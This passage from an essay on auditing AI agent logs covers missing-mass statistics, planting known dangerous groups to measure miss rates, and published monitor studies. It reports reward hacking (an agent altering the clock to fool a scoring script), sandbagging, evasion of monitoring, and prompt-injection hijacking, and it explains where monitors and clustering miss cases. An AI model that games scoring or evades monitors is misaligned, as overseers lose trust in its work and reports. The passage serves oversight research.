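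This estimate is far too coarse for a group of 50 transcripts. Each kind seen once adds 1/10,000 to it, which corresponds to 100 transcripts in the log, twice the size of the group. The error can be much larger than that. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case average squared error is about 0.61/n, which gives a typical error of 0.78/√n. With n = 10,000, that is 0.78 percentage points, or 7,800 transcripts. Reducing it to 50 transcripts would take a sample of about 244 million. A better estimator wouldn't help much, because the paper also proves that none can have a worst-case average squared error below 0.25/n.

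The unseen share is easier to estimate for some data than in the worst case, but the auditor would have to know in advance that the data are of this kind. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that without assumptions about how common the kinds are, no estimator of the unseen share can be relied on to have a small error relative to the share's size.

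The estimate also combines all unseen kinds into one total, so the 15,000 unseen transcripts could be 15,000 unique poems or could include the dangerous group. The total would have to be below 0.005% to rule out an unseen kind with 50 members.

The sorting also has to be correct. If it puts the dangerous transcripts under household chemistry, they count as a kind the auditor has already seen. Using k-means clusters as the kinds makes this worse, because with 100 clusters of about 100 transcripts each, hardly any cluster has only one member, so the estimate is close to zero for any log.

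*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) uses distance instead of sorting transcripts into kinds. A transcript counts as new if no other transcript in the sample lies within a chosen radius of it. However, a dangerous group still counts as covered if a harmless transcript in the sample lies within that radius.

### Planting groups to measure the miss rate

A more direct test is to put known dangerous groups into a copy of the log and see how many the audit finds:

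1. Write or collect groups of dangerous transcripts that differ in size, in how distinct they are, and in how many topics they cover.
2. Add them to the log before any sampling or summarising.
3. Run the whole pipeline and give the output to reviewers who don't know which transcripts are planted, or how many there are.
4. Count a group as found only if a reviewer reports the dangerous behaviour.
5. Plot the share of groups found against their size, with a separate line for each type of group.

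This tests the summaries, embedding, clustering, titles and reviewers together. It also covers category sizes that Clio's synthetic test could not, because each category in that test held 5% of the data.

The rule of three applies again, with groups in place of transcripts. If the audit finds all 60 planted groups, its miss rate is below 4.9% with 95% confidence. If it misses one, the limit rises to 7.7%, and if it misses three, to 12.4%. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would take 299 planted groups with no misses.

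These limits hold only for groups like the planted ones. If the 60 planted groups consist of 12 types with five groups each, finding all five of one type shows only that the miss rate for that type is below 45%. To make a claim about the hardest type, an auditor needs to plant about 60 groups of that type.

The planted groups have to differ from one another. If all 60 are about switching off logging, k-means may merge them into one group of 3,000, which is much easier to find than a group of 50. Planting too many at once also changes the review, because someone who has already seen 40 alarming titles will look harder for the next one. Groups in the same copy of the log share one clustering and one reviewer, so a poor clustering or a careless review could cause several to be missed together. Spreading them over several copies and reviewers is better.

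Artificial transcripts can also be too easy to group. *AgentDrift* (2026) is a collection of generated agent runs, some of which an attacker hijacks by hiding instructions in the material the agent reads. Of the 7,036 hidden instructions, 99.7% are unique, but many contain the same invented web domain. A detector that memorised this domain would catch a substantial fraction of the attacks without modelling the agent's behaviour. The domain recurs because each prompt for the generator included only one worked example, and the generator tends to reuse patterns. Clustering could similarly group planted transcripts by a shared name. An auditor should therefore generate planted transcripts with several models and prompts, then search them for repeated phrases.

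People can plant only behaviour they have thought of, but clustering is meant to find behaviour nobody expected. This limitation is the hardest to fix, though it helps to base some planted groups on real incidents and to ask someone outside the audit team to invent others.

### Which miss rates have researchers measured?

Most published tests measure whether a model recognises a behaviour that somebody has already described. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 agent transcripts for this purpose. They include 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking and 1,505 runs in which the model followed instructions to misbehave, mainly by sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

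Some of the misses were obvious. One agent was supposed to make a program faster but altered the clock so that the scoring script would measure a thousandth of the real time. The monitor gave this run a suspicion score of 0 and reported no interference with timers.

METR warns that its prompted cases are often obvious, so the results may overstate how well monitors would do against a model that was hiding its intentions. It found no unprompted examples of most kinds of sandbagging. METR also expects about 6% of the labels to be wrong among the 8,229 background runs it presumed harmless but didn't review, or about 490 runs. An auditor who plants groups in a real log has the same problem, and should check whether apparent false alarms are real.

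Mohl and colleagues compared two models with human reviewers on real transcripts. The sensitivities varied widely:

| Flaw in the test | Real cases among the transcripts checked | Found by GPT-5.4 | Found by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could get at the answer | 62 | 70% | 42% |
| The answer format was unclear | 20 | 25% | 45% |
| The agent could guess the answer | 19 | 93% | 44% |
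| The agent's tools were broken | 10 | 74% | 17% |

The figures are rough because there were so few real cases, and the 95% interval for the 17% figure runs from 0 to 46%. Counting a flag from either model raised the sensitivity to between 61% and 93%, but it also flagged 13 to 20% of sound transcripts.

The human reviewers checked a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones. In the top row of the table, GPT-5.4 flagged 52 of the 62 real cases, or 84%. But each missed case came from the unflagged transcripts, so it represented more unreviewed cases than a flagged one did. When the researchers weighted the cases to account for this, the figure fell to 70%. An auditor who skips this correction will underestimate the miss rate.

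Mohl and colleagues had aimed for 100 real cases per flaw, enough to show that true sensitivity is at least about 78% when measured sensitivity is 85%. If a flaw affects 10% of transcripts, collecting 100 cases means reading about 1,000 transcripts. At the dangerous group's share of 0.005%, it would mean reading two million, twice the size of the log, so planting artificial cases is more practical. The researchers did create artificial cases, but used them only to develop their prompts, not to measure the results.

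*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends using artificial cases when real ones are rare, checking transcripts that the model did not flag, and hiding the model's verdicts from human reviewers. In the tests by Mohl and colleagues, the reviewers could see those verdicts, which may have made the agreement look better than it was. The guide's example, a model that looks for refusals, scored an F1 of 0.998 on 400 samples. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so this score is weak evidence of how well a model would detect sabotage. Dubois and colleagues leave open how large a validation set should be.

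How much misses matter depends on the audit's purpose. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a search for rare dangerous acts should mainly avoid misses, since people can easily check the few cases it turns up. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* aimed instead to estimate how often agents misbehave in 8,600 real coding sessions. The researchers therefore worked mainly on removing false alarms, using a second model to challenge each case that the first had called severe. They found severe evasion of monitoring or review in 1.9% of the sessions from a public data set, a rate they call rare but not negligible. We can infer little from this figure about how many other cases the model overlooked.

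Almost half of those severe cases came from one user. A limit calculated for one month's log may therefore not hold the next month if a single user arrives or leaves.

The closest thing to a test of clustering with planted material comes from privacy research. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) put invented e-mail addresses, phone numbers and similar strings into about 60% of 3,000 artificial conversations, clustered the conversations with k-means, and checked which strings appeared in the cluster summaries. Even when the summaries quoted example conversations, only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings (2.8%) appeared in them. This was still a bad result for privacy, because 50 of the 52 clusters with planted strings exposed at least one. It also shows auditors how little of the content of single conversations reaches the summaries. The strings were scattered over all the topics, so the test doesn't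 measure whether a small group of conversations would get its own cluster.

Mehta also tried removing strings from the summaries and dropping clusters with fewer than 25 conversations. The number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32, while their average cohesion score rose from 0.653 to 0.662. An auditor who watched only that score would have seen a small improvement and missed the loss of 22 clusters.

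By design, the tests of *Hodoscope* did not measure what share of the bad behaviour was found. None of these studies planted small groups in a large log and counted how many a clustering pipeline showed to a reviewer, so an auditor has no published miss rate to use.

### A worked audit of a million transcripts

The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the prices and the statistics.

A company's coding agents completed 1,020,000 runs in October 2026. The auditor excludes 12,000 damaged records and 8,000 runs from customers who don't allow anyone to read them. The remaining million runs are the audit's population. Its findings don't apply to the other 20,000, which could easily contain a group of 50.

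**Sampling.** At 90,000 tokens per run, having Claude Haiku 5.5 read the full log costs about $9,000. Reading a subsample of 174,000 runs would cost about $1,600, but the subsample would have a 5% chance of containing too few members of a group of 50 to detect it. That chance alone would use up the permitted miss rate and leave no allowance for clustering errors, so the auditor pays for the full log.

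**Clustering.** In the summary prompt, the auditor asks what the agent did to logs, permissions or monitoring, and what it did that nobody had requested. "Nothing" is an allowed answer to both. The auditor then runs k-means with 10,000 clusters and no minimum cluster size. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 chats as an example of Clio's minimum, and under that rule a group of 50 would be dropped if k-means put one member in another cluster.

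If a cluster looks alarming, the auditor checks whether it reappears when random 80% subsamples of the data are clustered. The auditor first reads the clusters that do reappear, but never discards a cluster because its stability score is low.

**Planted groups.** The auditor prepares 360 groups, 60 for each combination of three sizes and two degrees of topic spread. Half of the groups involve similar tasks, and each of these groups' averages lies at least three standard deviations from the nearest large cluster. The other half each show one behaviour across unrelated tasks. The auditor adds 30 groups to each of twelve copies of the log, which makes each copy less than 0.2% larger, and gives each copy to a different reviewer. Reading the titles takes each reviewer 28 hours, or 336 hours in total, so people's time is likely to cost more than the computing.

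The reviewers find nothing alarming except planted groups, with these results:

| Size of group | Similar tasks: missed | Miss rate below | Unrelated tasks: missed | Miss rate below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9 of 60 | 25% | 38 of 60 | 74% |
| 50 | 0 of 60 | 4.9% | 19 of 60 | 43% |
| 100 | 0 of 60 | 4.9% | 3 of 60 | 12.4% |

Each limit has 95% confidence on its own. With six limits, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 30%, so the auditor should decide before the test which type of group the main claim will cover. Here, the main claim covers groups of 50 with similar tasks.

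**Random reading.** Clustering did badly on behaviour spread over unrelated tasks, so the auditor also has a stronger model read 10,000 random transcripts in full. In a separate test, this model detected 85 of 100 known cases, so its sensitivity is probably at least 78%. It finds no dangerous transcripts in the random sample, which implies that the full million contain at most about 385 of the tested kinds. This limit is weak, but it doesn't depend on the clustering.

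### The sentence the auditor may sign

| The auditor may sign | The auditor may not sign |
|---|---|
| "We searched 1,000,000 of the 1,020,000 agent runs from October 2026 and found no dangerous group. In tests, the same procedure found all 60 planted groups of 50 runs with similar tasks and a separation of at least three standard deviations. With 95% confidence, it misses fewer than 5% of groups like these. It missed 19 of 60 groups of the same size spread over unrelated tasks." | "Our subsamples agreed on the clusters and we found nothing dangerous. We are therefore 95% confident that the log contains no dangerous group of 50 or more runs." |

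The statement on the left describes how the procedure performed on groups of a stated kind, and anyone with the planted groups could check it. The statement on the right covers every kind of dangerous group, including those the procedure often missed in the test.

It also confuses the reliability of the search with the chance that the log is clean. Suppose that before the audit there was a 20% chance that the log held a dangerous group of 50. If the procedure misses 5% of such groups, an audit that finds nothing reduces that chance to 1.2%. If it misses 19 in 60, the chance falls only to 7.3%. The auditor can report these figures only with the 20%, which comes from judgement and not from the log.

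The signed statement also applies only to the procedure that the auditor tested. Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating the whole set-up after any change of model, since models can respond differently to the same prompt. A change in the data can matter as much. When Mohl and colleagues moved from single tasks to conversations with a simulated user, GPT-5.4 mistook ordinary exchanges for an information leak. A company that changes its summariser, or adds customer-service chats to a log of coding runs, therefore needs a new set of planted groups before anyone signs again.
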